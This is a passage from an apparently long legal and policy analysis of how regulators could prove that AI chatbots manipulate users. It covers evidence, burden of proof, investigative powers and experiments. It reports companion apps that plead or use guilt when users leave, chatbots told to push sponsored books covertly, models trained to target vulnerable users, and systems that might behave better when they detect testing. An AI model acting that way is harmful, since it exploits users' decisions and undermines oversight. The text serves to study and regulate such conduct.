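Screenshots were the most effective evidence in court, but only when paired with a simple rule. ROSCA requires sellers to disclose the terms before collecting billing information, and the blacklist treats a false time limit as always unfair, so a screenshot of the violation left little to argue about. When the rule required a judgement, such as whether a page was "clear" or a process "simple", screenshots of the same website did not settle the question.

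Internal documents and experiments probably affected the size of the settlements more than the court record suggests. A company has good reason to settle if it would otherwise have to explain a phrase like "an unspoken cancer" to a jury. But it may also settle to avoid the cost of a trial or the risk of a larger penalty, so a settlement doesn't show that the same documents would have won a judgment.

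The authorities' success also depended on which cases they chose. Leiser, drawing on his and Cristiana Santos's study of enforcement decisions, distinguishes three levels of dark pattern. Regulators can usually identify visible ones, such as a pre-ticked box, by looking. "Darker" patterns, such as strategically concealing information, become clear only after the event and require a careful audit. The "darkest" patterns lie beneath the interface, and uncovering them takes deep technical expertise.

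Most of the cases that ended in a fine or a payment concerned the first two levels. Leiser also argues that the Digital Services Act's ban on deceptive design reaches only the interface, which he compares to regulating the colour of a house's walls but not its foundations. A chatbot that has learned which users to flatter belongs mostly to his third level, where authorities have had almost no success so far.

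### What could replace a screenshot of a chatbot?

These cases have already dealt with personalisation. Amazon adapted its Prime offer to each customer's history and shopping cart, but it chose among pages that its staff had designed, so the FTC could show the judge examples. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so no single page represents the product.

A transcript is still excellent proof of one conversation. A chatbot's words are normally stored as they are produced, whereas the Polish authority in the Orange Polska case had no automatic record of what couriers said at the door. One transcript may be enough in consumer law, since the UPC ruling allows a case over a single false answer. Under the AI Act's manipulation ban, however, the provider could call one bad answer an accident.

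The authority can therefore do what the ACM did in the Fortnite shop and record the system repeatedly. Officials could pose as customers, put the same request to a chatbot many times and count how often it responds with a false deadline or a guilt-inducing plea. If a chatbot does this in 2% of conversations, an official who holds 50 has about a 36% chance of never seeing it, and one who holds 150 has about a 5% chance.

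That calculation assumes that every tester is equally likely to trigger the behaviour. Against a model that targets only susceptible users, like those Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained, a tester who showed no sign of susceptibility could hold thousands of conversations and find nothing. Testers would need to pose as people who were, for example, recently widowed, in debt or recovering from an addiction. For a companion app with a long memory, officials might have to keep up the role for weeks. The system might also behave better if it recognised a test.

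#### Logs, prompts and targets

The provider's logs of real conversations avoid these problems because they record the users whom the system actually treated differently. An authority could take every conversation in which someone tried to cancel a subscription, count the replies that pleaded with the user, and check whether the user stayed. This evidence would resemble the records of what members did inside Iliad, but would also include the words that preceded each decision. Because the logs contain a lot of private information, investigators would have to work on samples with names removed. They would also need a definition of pleading that they could defend against the company's expert. Whether an authority can obtain the logs depends on its legal powers.

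System prompts, the written instructions a company gives a model before the user's conversation begins, are the closest equivalent to the Iliad document. Suppose a companion app's prompt includes the sentence "If the user mentions leaving, remind them how lonely they were before they met you." A judge could understand that without an expert, and it would also help to prove purpose if the AI Act requires such proof. Companies edit their prompts often, so the authority needs the version in force on the day in question. A prompt without such instructions proves much less, because a model told only to be warm and helpful may have learned manipulative tactics in training.

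Investigators should also ask what the company rewarded the system for during training. The training signal may come from users' ratings, the length of a conversation, purchases or renewals. Records of the training objective would show what the system was pushed towards, which is relevant to whether it had the "objective" of distorting behaviour. These records would not be enough by themselves, because almost every business wants its customers to return, and a chatbot rewarded for renewals might get them by being useful.

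Targets set for staff have the same weakness, but they can show what managers did when usefulness and engagement conflicted. The best document in a future case might be a memo showing that a team knew a new version made users feel guilty and kept them online longer, and released it because retention had improved. The company would then find it hard to argue that the effect was accidental. A higher retention target that doesn't mention the tactic is ordinary business.

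#### Experiments on whole models

AI companies run A/B tests too, but the results are harder to interpret than Credit Karma's. Credit Karma compared two short claims, so the difference in clicks had an obvious cause. Two versions of a model can differ in everything they say. If users of the newer version stay 10% longer, the reason may be flattery, better answers or both. The authority would have to compare conversations from the two groups, or find a test in which the company had changed only the suspect behaviour. Academic researchers have begun to run such tests, and their methods could help where the company has not run one.

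Complaints will probably be less useful against manipulative AI than they were against Epic. A parent can see a charge of several hundred dollars, but someone a chatbot has talked into a decision may think it was entirely his own idea. A low number of complaints would therefore not show that a system is harmless. Relatives or a bank employee who asks why a customer is emptying his savings account may notice first, so an authority should not rely on users' complaints alone.

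AI offers one kind of evidence that none of the dark-pattern cases had. An investigator with the same model, system prompt, settings and stored memories can rerun a conversation and change one fact, which nobody can do with a human salesman. If the chatbot recommends an expensive loan whenever the user mentions losing a job, and a cheaper one when the user doesn't, the difference is good evidence that the system is responding to the user's vulnerability. Because models do not always give the same answer, the investigator would repeat both versions many times.

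Investigators can test the model behind a disputed answer only if someone has kept it. Providers replace versions within months, while the FTC's case against Amazon concerned practices that went back to 2014. An order like the one against Credit Karma could require a company to preserve old versions, prompts and test results, but that order came after the investigation, so the first case against a provider will depend on what the provider happened to keep. Investigators should not fill gaps by asking the chatbot why it gave an answer, because it may produce a fluent explanation that has little to do with the actual cause.

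## Who has to produce the evidence, and how strong must it be?

If a provider has deleted the version of a chatbot that a customer complains about, the deletion may damage either side's case, depending on who has to prove what happened. The UCPD mostly leaves the burden of proof to national law, and normally whoever alleges an unfair practice has to prove it. The directive makes an exception for factual claims, which a court or authority can require the trader to back up. The AI Act has no such rule for its manipulation ban.

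### How judges decide what consumers would do

Under *Gut Springenheide*, judges can normally decide for themselves how the average consumer would react. In a 2003 case about an advertiser's claim to be the market leader, Germany's Federal Court of Justice confirmed that judges who belong to an advertisement's audience can normally decide how people understand it without hearing evidence.

Letting judges rely on their own experience is quick and cheap, and it works reasonably well for a supermarket leaflet because judges buy groceries themselves. It works less well for a companion app. Few judges will have talked to one every night for six months, and a judge who reads the transcript a year later will probably find the app's appeals to the user easy to resist.

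Experts can explain how people in that position tend to behave. Conventus Law, a legal news service, understands *Compass Banca* to mean that the parties can use behavioural evidence to challenge the presumption that consumers are well informed and careful. The Dutch ACM thinks this does not go far enough and wants the legal definition itself to reflect that consumers have limited time and attention and often rely on mental shortcuts. Authorities would then not have to prove this in every case, but they would still have to show that a particular practice exploited it.

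Surveys have the advantage of asking real people, who can misread packaging that a court thought clear, as the coffee-pack experiment showed. Because some people will misunderstand almost anything, a careful survey also shows a harmless version to a second group and counts only the difference in misunderstanding between the groups.

Surveys are expensive, the wording of a question can produce the answer, and each side tends to commission one that helps it, as happened in the Amazon case. In *Interflora v Marks & Spencer* (2012), a trade mark dispute that used a similar average-consumer standard, the English Court of Appeal told judges to admit a survey only if it was likely to be of real value and worth its cost. A more basic problem is that most surveys measure what people understood, whereas the UCPD test concerns what they would have done.

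Courts have not agreed on how many people must be misled:

| Share misled | Case or practice | Was it enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | *Johnson & Johnson-Merck v Rhone-Poulenc Rorer*, US, 1994 | No |
| 10–15% | Older German case law | Often |
| 10–15% | *Firestone v FTC*, US, 1973 | Yes |
| 15% | *Novartis v Johnson & Johnson-Merck*, US, 2002 | Yes |
| 15–20% | German Federal Court of Justice, on an advertised minimum return, 2003 | No |

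German commentators now usually put the threshold between a quarter and a third. The American figures are lower partly because the FTC asks only whether a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers would take the misleading message from an advertisement. The two other American cases were suits between competing drug companies.

All these thresholds assume that everyone sees the same advertisement. A chatbot that manipulated only the most susceptible 2% of its ten million users would fall below every threshold, despite manipulating 200,000 people. A survey would have to question people who resemble the users the system targeted. Even then, respondents would be reading messages written for someone else, without the weeks of conversation that made those messages effective.

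### Claims the trader has to back up

Article 12 of the UCPD requires member states to give their courts or authorities two powers. The first is to order a trader to produce evidence that a factual claim is accurate, if this seems appropriate given the circumstances and the trader's legitimate interests. The second is to treat the claim as inaccurate if the trader produces no evidence or too little.

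Suppose a hotel website's chatbot tells a customer that only two rooms are left at this price. An outsider can hardly disprove that, but the site's operator can check its booking records in minutes. If the operator refuses to produce them, the authority may treat the statement as false. The same rule would apply to a provider that advertises its companion app as proven to reduce loneliness.

The rule helps an authority prove that a claim was false, but the authority must still show that the claim was likely to change a decision. The rule also covers only factual claims. "If you leave, I'll have no one" is arguably one, but "please don't go" is not. The article refers to civil and administrative proceedings, so it would not have helped the Danish prosecutors in the Canal Digital case.

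American law puts the burden on the advertiser earlier. Since the 1970s the FTC has required companies to have evidence for a product claim when they make it. A simple claim that a product works needs a "reasonable basis". How much evidence that takes depends on factors such as the harm a false claim could do and how easily the company could have tested it. A claim that the product is scientifically proven to work needs evidence that would satisfy scientists in the field.

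The leading modern example is *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC* (Srinivasan, 2015), decided by a federal appeals court in Washington. POM, which sold pomegranate juice, spent more than $35 million on medical research and advertised the results widely. In one small study, ten patients drank the juice for a year and nine did not. An indicator of plaque in the arteries fell by up to 30% among the drinkers. Two larger randomised trials, with 73 and 289 patients, found no significant difference. POM still promoted the 30% figure in seventy newspaper and magazine advertisements in 2008 and 2009 without mentioning the larger trials.

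POM was also selective about a study on erectile dysfunction. The juice made no significant difference on a scientifically validated questionnaire, but came close to a significant one on a single unvalidated question. POM publicised only the result from the unvalidated question.

The FTC had to show that POM's advertisements conveyed the claim that pomegranate juice prevents disease, that POM lacked the evidence experts would require, and that the claim mattered to buyers, a point POM did not dispute. It did not have to prove that the juice fails to prevent disease. The court upheld the FTC's finding that experts would expect at least one randomised controlled trial, but rejected a blanket requirement of two such trials before POM could make any future claim about disease. *D.C. Circuit Upholds FTC on POM's Advertising, Strikes Two-Study Standard* (Villafranco, 2015) attributes the rejection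 to the First Amendment's protection of free speech. So even when the company has to supply the evidence, the authority must be able to justify how much it demands.

An AI provider could easily repeat POM's mistake. If it ran five tests for manipulation, failed four and announced that "testing shows our assistant respects your choices", both Article 12 and the American rule would give an authority a good starting point for challenging the claim. But these rules do little against a manipulative system whose provider makes no such claim, because the provider then has nothing to substantiate.

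### How certain must the authority be?

The standard of proof for a fine varies from country to country:

- In Germany, judges apply rules borrowed from criminal procedure to administrative fines. They must be convinced of the infringement beyond reasonable doubt. Most German cases on unfair practices are civil suits for an order to stop, so this standard rarely matters for consumer law there.
- Dutch courts require the authority to prove the infringement and give the company the benefit of any doubt.
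- Italian administrative courts have accepted a lower standard in some competition cases, asking whether an infringement was more likely than not.
- In the United States, the FTC also has to show that its allegations are more likely true than not. On appeal, a court accepts the FTC's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them, and POM lost most of its appeal on that basis.

These differences matter less when the law requires only that an effect was likely. The Rotterdam court upheld the fine on Epic because the ACM had made an influence on children sufficiently plausible, even though Dutch law gives companies the benefit of the doubt. The ACM had to be sure of what the shop looked like, but not that any child had bought something because of it.

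The AI Act may require more proof, because it applies the word "likely" to the harm but not to the distortion. If a court therefore required actual distortion, a German authority might have to show beyond reasonable doubt that a chatbot, and not the user's own judgment, produced a particular decision. That would be nearly impossible in most cases, so the Commission's more lenient reading matters at least as much for proof as for the definition of the ban.

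### How far the burden can move

The ban would be easier to enforce if providers had to prove that their systems do not manipulate people. Consumer groups have asked for a similar rule in consumer law. BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would require businesses to prove compliance once consumers signal possible misconduct. The DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on EU platform law, proposes more narrowly that traders should have to explain a practice and disclose the relevant evidence when there are signs that it is unfair. It argues that outsiders cannot be expected to find the proof because digital services can hide their attempts to steer people. The Commission has also asked for views on shifting the burden of proof where consumers or authorities have "disproportionate difficulty" in obtaining information, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Digital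 Regulation*.

The presumption of innocence limits how far such a shift can go. In *Menarini Diagnostics v Italy* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights treated a €6 million competition fine from Italy's AGCM as criminal in nature, although Italian law classed it as administrative. A fine of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover would almost certainly count as criminal too. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also guarantees the presumption, and the Court of Justice applies it to competition fines.

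But the presumption of innocence does not rule out every inference against a company. In *Salabiaku v France* (1988), the Strasbourg court allowed legal presumptions within reasonable limits, provided they reflect what is at stake and leave the accused able to defend themselves. The Court of Justice took a similar view in *Spector Photo Group* (2009), where a Belgian company had bought its own shares while it held inside information. The regulator could presume that the company had used the information, as long as the company could rebut this.

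*E.ON Energie* (2012) is even closer to the problem of AI. During a competition inspection, Commission officials sealed an office door overnight and found signs the next morning that someone had broken the seal. E.ON suggested that vibrations, a cleaning product or the age of the seal might explain the marks. The Court of Justice upheld a €38 million fine. The Commission's evidence was sufficient in principle, so E.ON had to prove its alternative explanation, not just raise the possibility.

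An authority could reason in the same way about a chatbot. Suppose it shows through repeated tests that the chatbot sends pleading messages to distressed users who try to cancel, but not to other users. The provider might answer that the chatbot sends them because those users also ask for more help. The authority could fairly expect the provider to support that answer with its own data. It would be much harder to justify a rule under which one complaint obliges a provider to prove that its chatbot never manipulates anyone, because no amount of testing can prove that.

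Legislators have more room to shift the burden of proof when the authority only wants to change the system. The presumption of innocence protects people and companies from punishment, and an order to remove a feature is not necessarily a punishment. A legislator could therefore let an authority order changes when a provider fails to explain suspicious behaviour, but require full proof before any fine. This seems to me the most defensible arrangement, although a provider ordered to withdraw its main product may see little difference between the order and a punishment.

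### What investigators can demand

These arguments matter only if the authority can obtain evidence. In cross-border cases, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/2394* (2017) lets consumer authorities demand relevant documents and data in any format, inspect premises and make test purchases, if necessary under a false identity. An official can therefore subscribe to a companion app as an invented customer and try to cancel.

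Authorities that enforce the AI Act get most of their powers from *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), a general law on product safety checks. Article 14 lets them require documents, technical specifications and data, including access to "embedded software" where they need it to assess compliance. They can also enter business premises, and they can buy samples under a false identity and reverse-engineer them. The AI Act extends these powers to every AI system, and officials can test a system remotely.

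The AI Act adds stronger powers, but only for high-risk systems. Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Article 74* (official text as of July 2026) gives authorities full access to these systems' documentation and to their training, validation and testing data. Paragraph 13 lets authorities see the source code if other checks have proved insufficient and they need it to assess compliance with the special requirements for high-risk systems. The manipulation ban is not one of those requirements, so paragraph 13 does not give authorities access to source code for a manipulation case, even if the system is high-risk.

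Most companion apps and shopping assistants are unlikely to be high-risk, which leaves a gap in authorities' access, though its size is open to argument. A provider would say that legislators had no reason to grant special access for high-risk systems if Article 14 already gave authorities the same access for all products. An authority could reply that paragraph 12 applies "without prejudice" to the general powers, and that Article 14 covers data and technical information about any product. The authority has the better argument for system prompts, test results and records of what a company rewarded its model for, since these are ordinary company documents and data. Its claim to an entire training set is weaker.

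Investigators probably lose less than it might seem by not having a language model's source code. The code reveals little about whether the model flatters lonely people, because that behaviour depends mainly on what the model learned in training. Rerunning the customer's conversation would help investigators more. Article 14 lets them test what is on sale today, but it does not clearly entitle them to run a version the provider has withdrawn.

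There is another gap when a small company builds its app on someone else's model. The European Union (2024) lets national authorities obtain information about the underlying model through the Commission's AI Office, but only when they are investigating a high-risk system. For an ordinary companion app, the authority has to rely on its general powers and whatever the model's developer agrees to explain.

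The AI Office is better equipped. Under amendments the European Union adopted in July 2026, it supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as those built into very large online platforms and search engines. It can order companies to give it access to these systems, explain them, and keep the data and documents it considers necessary, whether or not the systems are high-risk. It can also question staff during an inspection and impose daily penalties on a company that ignores a formal request.

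| Power | Consumer authority | National AI authority | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a system under a false identity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Demand company documents and data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full access to training data | No express right | High-risk systems only | Express right for high-risk systems only |
| Order access to and explanations of a system | No express right | No express right | Yes |
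| Order a company to preserve evidence | Depends on national law | Depends on national law | Yes |

A customer manipulated by a major developer's own chatbot may therefore benefit from a much more thorough investigation than a customer manipulated by a small company's app, even if the two products behave identically. The AI Office may use the evidence it collects under these powers only for the purposes of the AI Act, so a consumer authority cannot count on using that evidence in a UCPD case.

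### What a provider could fairly be required to keep

The AI Office can act up to five years after an infringement ends, long after most providers will have replaced the model. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to generate logs automatically, and providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties start in December 2027 at the earliest and do not cover ordinary chatbots.

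The least burdensome duty would be to keep a dated record of each version of the system, including its model, system prompt and settings. Companies that build their own models could also keep those models for five years, since storing a retired model costs very little compared with training it. A company that licenses a model could record which version it used, and the developer could keep the model itself.

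Providers could also have a duty to record what they rewarded a model for in training and the results of every test for manipulation. POM's conduct shows why the unfavourable results have to be included. The duty would have to include running such tests, or a provider could avoid it by not testing.

Conversations are more difficult to store, because a leak of five years of them would seriously endanger a companion app's users. It would be more reasonable to keep a random sample with names removed, along with any conversations in which someone complained or tried to cancel, and to delete both after a shorter period unless an investigation has begun. Users could keep their own transcripts if the app offered downloads.

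Companies can disclose evidence to authorities without making it public. Regulation 2019/1020 already requires authorities to respect commercial secrecy, and normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before they take a measure against it. A provider that has to explain why a model behaves in a certain way may need longer. In *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could demand existing documents and factual answers from a company, but could not force it to admit an infringement.

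ECC-Net, the network of European Consumer Centres, wants traders to document consumers' consent to subscriptions, with a rebuttable presumption against traders who cannot prove it. A similar rule could apply to AI systems. If a provider had to keep a system prompt and cannot produce it, an authority could presume that the prompt contained the instruction that the authority's tests suggest. The provider could rebut this with other evidence, such as an earlier draft or testimony from the engineer who wrote the prompt. The authority would still have to prove that the system distorted people's decisions and that significant harm was at least reasonably likely.

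## How can an AI system's effect on people's decisions be measured?

An authority that has a chatbot's prompts and logs still does not know what users would have decided without the chatbot, and nobody can observe that for a single person. Randomised experiments like Credit Karma's A/B tests avoid this problem by comparing groups. Academics have run similar experiments on dark patterns and, more recently, on chatbots, and an authority could copy most of their methods.

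### Sign-ups with and without dark patterns

The best-known experiment, described in Luguri and Strahilevitz's *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), predates modern chatbots. The researchers gave roughly 2,000 American adults a survey about privacy, then offered them a data protection plan that was free at first and later carried a monthly fee. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, participants believed their own money was at stake, but the researchers never charged anyone and explained the experiment at the end.

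Among participants who could simply accept or decline, 11.3% accepted. The rate was 25.8% for a mildly manipulative version, which recommended accepting and made declining take extra steps. It was 41.9% for an aggressive version, which also made people who tried to decline sit through screens of information and answer a confusing question.

The aggressive version provoked a strong backlash, but the mild one did not, even though it more than doubled sign-ups. An authority that waited for complaints would therefore probably miss the mild version. In a second experiment, which tested patterns separately, hidden information and trick questions worked well, but messages telling people to act now did not increase purchases. The UCPD's blacklist bans false time limits outright, which helps authorities because they might struggle to prove that each countdown timer changes decisions.

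In Europe, the main earlier work is the European Commission's *Behavioural study on unfair commercial practices in the digital environment*, published in 2022. It found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the most popular websites and apps, which shows how common the patterns are but not how well they work. The study also included an experiment on whether people chose offers that matched their own preferences. Among those who saw dark patterns, about 47% of average consumers and 51% of vulnerable consumers chose one that did not. The small gap between the two groups gives some support to Helberger's argument that vulnerability is not confined to special groups.

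Both studies tested fixed screens, for which it is easy to design a neutral version that shows the same offer with two equally prominent buttons. A neutral chatbot is harder to define.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, combined an audit of real apps with experiments on people. In the audit, a language model played the user, chatting briefly and then saying goodbye, 200 times for each of six apps. In the five ordinary commercial apps, 374 of 1,000 replies used a manipulative tactic, such as complaining that the user was leaving too soon. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never used one, so a companion app can evidently work without them.

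The researchers then had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion they had built, and told them to say goodbye in a message. The companion replied at random with either a neutral message or a manipulative one from the audit. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
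| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

People stayed out of curiosity and anger, not enjoyment or guilt. In a sample of conversations that continued, three-quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave.

The message that hinted at a secret worked best and is also the hardest to attack in court. In a follow-up experiment, participants were no more inclined to quit the app, warn others or sue over that message than over a neutral farewell. They reacted much more strongly to messages that pleaded with them or pretended to restrain them. If judges look for the discomfort that the Court of Justice described in Orange Polska, they will tend to find it in the less effective messages.

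A company's lawyers would notice weaknesses in the experiment. It measured extra minutes, not purchases, and participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to. The neutral farewell also closed the conversation, while the other messages invited an answer. A question that is hardly manipulative, such as "Will you be back tomorrow?", might also have kept people talking.

### Buying a book from a biased chatbot

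Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured something closer to the UCPD's transactional decision. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue and secretly designated one in five books, picked at random, as sponsored. The sponsored books were therefore no better on average than the rest, and a reader who chose freely would pick one about 20% of the time.

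In one experiment, 22.4% of participants chose a sponsored book when an ordinary search page put those books at the top. The share was 26.8% with a chatbot that listed the sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, and 61.2% when the researchers instructed the chatbot to push the sponsored books. An authority could test a shopping assistant the same way, choosing at random which products it promotes so that a preference for better products could not explain the result.

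Warning participants and labelling the books "Sponsored" reduced the figure only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. A trader could therefore comply with a disclosure rule and keep most of the chatbot's effect on people's choices. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, 40.7% of participants still chose a sponsored book, and few could identify what it had promoted.

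The chatbots rarely invented facts. They mainly praised the sponsored books, added caveats about the others or described them perfunctorily. An authority searching the transcripts would find few false statements, though it might argue that the overall presentation was misleading.

After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, they let participants reconsider whether to keep the book or take a dollar instead. Roughly a third had kept the book, and in the groups with a persuasive chatbot that share fell by about 5 points, so most people who had kept their book stood by the choice. A company could use this to argue that nobody was harmed, but the chatbot may still have influenced their decisions, since someone can be happy with a book and still have chosen another one without the sales talk. The experiment covered only cheap books and a single session, so it is unclear whether the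 same tactics would sell a loan.

### Counting manipulative messages

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so developers also use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test prompts with a scoring method. *DarkBench* (2025), by Esben Kran and colleagues, contains 660 prompts designed to elicit six kinds of behaviour classed as dark patterns, including flattery, favouring the developer's own products and discouraging users from leaving. Other language models judge the answers. Models at the time showed such behaviour in about half of the tests. The researchers acknowledge that their perspectives may have shaped their definitions of a dark pattern, and a company could fairly raise this in court.

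Later benchmarks test longer exchanges. OpenDeception uses AI agents to simulate conversations in which deception might occur, and PersuSafety checks whether a model refuses to persuade people by unethical means. These tests are cheap enough to repeat for every new version of a model. But they cannot show whether a message would have worked on a person, and simulated users may react differently from real ones.

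*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) examines both a model's propensity, meaning how often it uses manipulative tactics, and its efficacy, meaning how often people change their beliefs or behaviour. The distinction fits the AI Act's manipulation ban fairly well, because propensity is evidence of a manipulative technique and efficacy is evidence of distorted behaviour.

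The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, with tasks on public policy, investments and food supplements. They gave two versions of the model the same hidden goal. One was told to use tactics such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. The other was not given these tactics and was told not to deceive. A third group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to a model.

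In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first version's messages contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% of the second version's. Both versions changed more minds than the cards, but the difference between them was not statistically significant. In the investment task, the first version did better on only one of four measures. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while disparaging other groups was associated with more. These were correlations, and the researchers did not correct for testing many of them, so a court should not rely on any single one.

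An authority therefore cannot assume that a model that manipulates more often has more effect, or that one that manipulates rarely has little effect, because the rare attempts could come when manipulation works best. Propensity is hard even to define for political or moral questions, as *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) points out, because these questions have no objectively wrong answer to push people towards.

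### Persuasion is not manipulation

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation in much the same way as the European Commission. The distinction is clear enough in theory, but an experiment that only counts how many people change their minds cannot show which of the two occurred.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI systems with that of ordinary people, champion debaters and professional fundraisers in 18,978 conversations. On questions of British policy, the debaters moved opinions by about 8 points on a 100-point scale and the AI systems by about 13. In a test with real money, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the fundraisers raised the average gift by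 7 pence and the AI by 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from the volume of information. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and replied almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Most of its persuasion looks lawful, since the researchers had instructed it to argue with facts and evidence.

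Some of what the AI presented as fact was inaccurate, and participants mostly could not tell. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with changed opinions as accurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt they had been lied to.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models could move average belief substantially in either direction, and participants trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy. When the researchers instructed a model to use only accurate information, it became much less effective at promoting the theory.

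The size of an AI system's effect on people's decisions is a poor guide to whether the influence was legitimate. If authorities treated every large effect as manipulation, they would condemn an AI tutor that talks people out of a false belief. If they ignored small effects, they would excuse systems that use deception with little success.

A better approach is to compare the suspect system with an honest version of itself. If a chatbot lies, the provider can run the same model under the instruction that Costello and colleagues used. If it appeals to guilt, the provider can remove the appeal and leave the rest of the message unchanged. The difference between the two versions' effects on people's decisions shows what the questionable technique added.

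This comparison also fits the AI Act's wording, which requires that the technique, not the whole system, cause a decision that people "would not have otherwise taken". Without this requirement, a provider could be blamed for an effect that plain facts would have produced. In the DeepMind results, for example, an authority that compared the manipulative model only with the information cards would have attributed to manipulation an effect that the other version nearly matched.

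A judge cannot decide from a comparison alone, even a perfect one, whether a guilt appeal is an illegitimate technique, because that is a legal and moral question. But an experiment can help by testing people's understanding as well as their choices. If buyers who saw the appeal are less able than other buyers to state the price or name an alternative, that is fairly direct evidence that the appeal impaired their ability to make an informed decision.

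### A worked trial

Suppose the provider of a companion app tests two replies to users who say goodbye. Both mention the paid subscription, but one is neutral and the other adds a guilt appeal. The provider shows each reply to 10,000 randomly chosen users. After the neutral reply, 400 people (4.0%) subscribe, and after the guilt appeal, 520 (5.2%) do.

The difference is 1.2 percentage points. Some of that could be luck, and the standard error measures how much luck to expect:

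√(0.040 × 0.960 / 10,000 + 0.052 × 0.948 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0030, or 0.3 points

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result, from about 0.6 to 1.8 points. If the appeal made no difference, a gap this large would appear in only about one in 20,000 trials.

The provider could have managed with fewer users. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, each group needs about

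(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0384 + 0.0493) / 0.012² ≈ 4,800 users

Detecting smaller effects requires far more people. If the appeal raised subscriptions only from 4.0% to 4.3%, each group would need about 69,000 users. An authority should therefore be sceptical of a company that offers a small test as proof of innocence. With 500 users per group, the test would miss the 1.2-point effect about 85% of the time.

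The trial is strong evidence under the UCPD, where the test is whether a practice is likely to change decisions. It is less conclusive on the AI Act's requirement of appreciable impairment. The appeal produced one extra subscriber for every 83 people who saw it, but that average doesn't show whether it influenced everyone slightly or a few people strongly.

The guilt appeal could fairly be compared with an honest reminder of what the subscription includes, as well as with the neutral reply. Suppose a third group of 10,000 gets such a reminder, and 4.9% subscribe. The rate for the guilt appeal is then only 0.3 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.9. The provider could argue that most of the effect came from mentioning the benefits, and the authority would need a larger trial to refute that.

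### Why no single buyer can prove it

The guilt appeal led to 120 more subscriptions than the neutral reply, or about 23% of the 520 people who subscribed after seeing it. The practice clearly caused sales, but a subscriber who sues for her money back can show only a 23% chance that it caused her own subscription. A court that asks whether the appeal was more likely than not the cause would require more than 50%.

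The 23% is a minimum, because the appeal may also have put some people off. If it put off 100 of the 400 who would have subscribed anyway, it must have persuaded 220 others, and the share rises to 42%. The trial cannot show whether this happened, because it records only the totals.

A buyer is in a stronger position when a practice more than doubles the rate. The table shows the same calculation for the experiments on sign-ups and books.

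| Practice | Rate in the comparison group | Rate with the practice | Minimum share of choices the practice caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild dark patterns (Luguri and Strahilevitz) | 11.3% | 25.8% | 56% |
| Aggressive dark patterns (Luguri and Strahilevitz) | 11.3% | 41.9% | 73% |
| Chatbot told to push sponsored books (Salvi and colleagues) | 26.8% | 61.2% | 56% |
| The same, with its intentions hidden (Salvi and colleagues) | 26.8% | 40.7% | 34% |
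| Guilt appeal (worked trial) | 4.0% | 5.2% | 23% |

A buyer below the 50% line needs evidence about her own case, such as a transcript in which she refuses twice and then gives in right after the appeal. An authority does not need such evidence, because it can act against the practice without identifying the 120.

### Users the average hides

The worked trial assumes that the appeal goes to everyone. A system that has learned to manipulate only susceptible people, like the models that Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained, is much harder to detect with such a trial. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and manipulation raises their subscription rate from 4% to 24%. The overall rate rises only from 4.0% to 4.4%. A trial with 10,000 users per group would fail to detect that increase about seven times in ten, and a reliable trial would need about 39,000 per group.

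If investigators knew which users were susceptible, they would need only about 50 per group. They might look at users who had mentioned a bereavement or a debt. They have to choose these types of user before they see the results, because someone who checks twenty types afterwards, at the usual 5% threshold, should expect to find one "effect" by chance even if the system is harmless.

### From the laboratory to ordinary use

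People in experiments are attentive because researchers pay them to be. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tried to study persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the open conversation moved it by 21.

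The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise finds no evidence that AI's persuasive power in studies has carried over into the real world.

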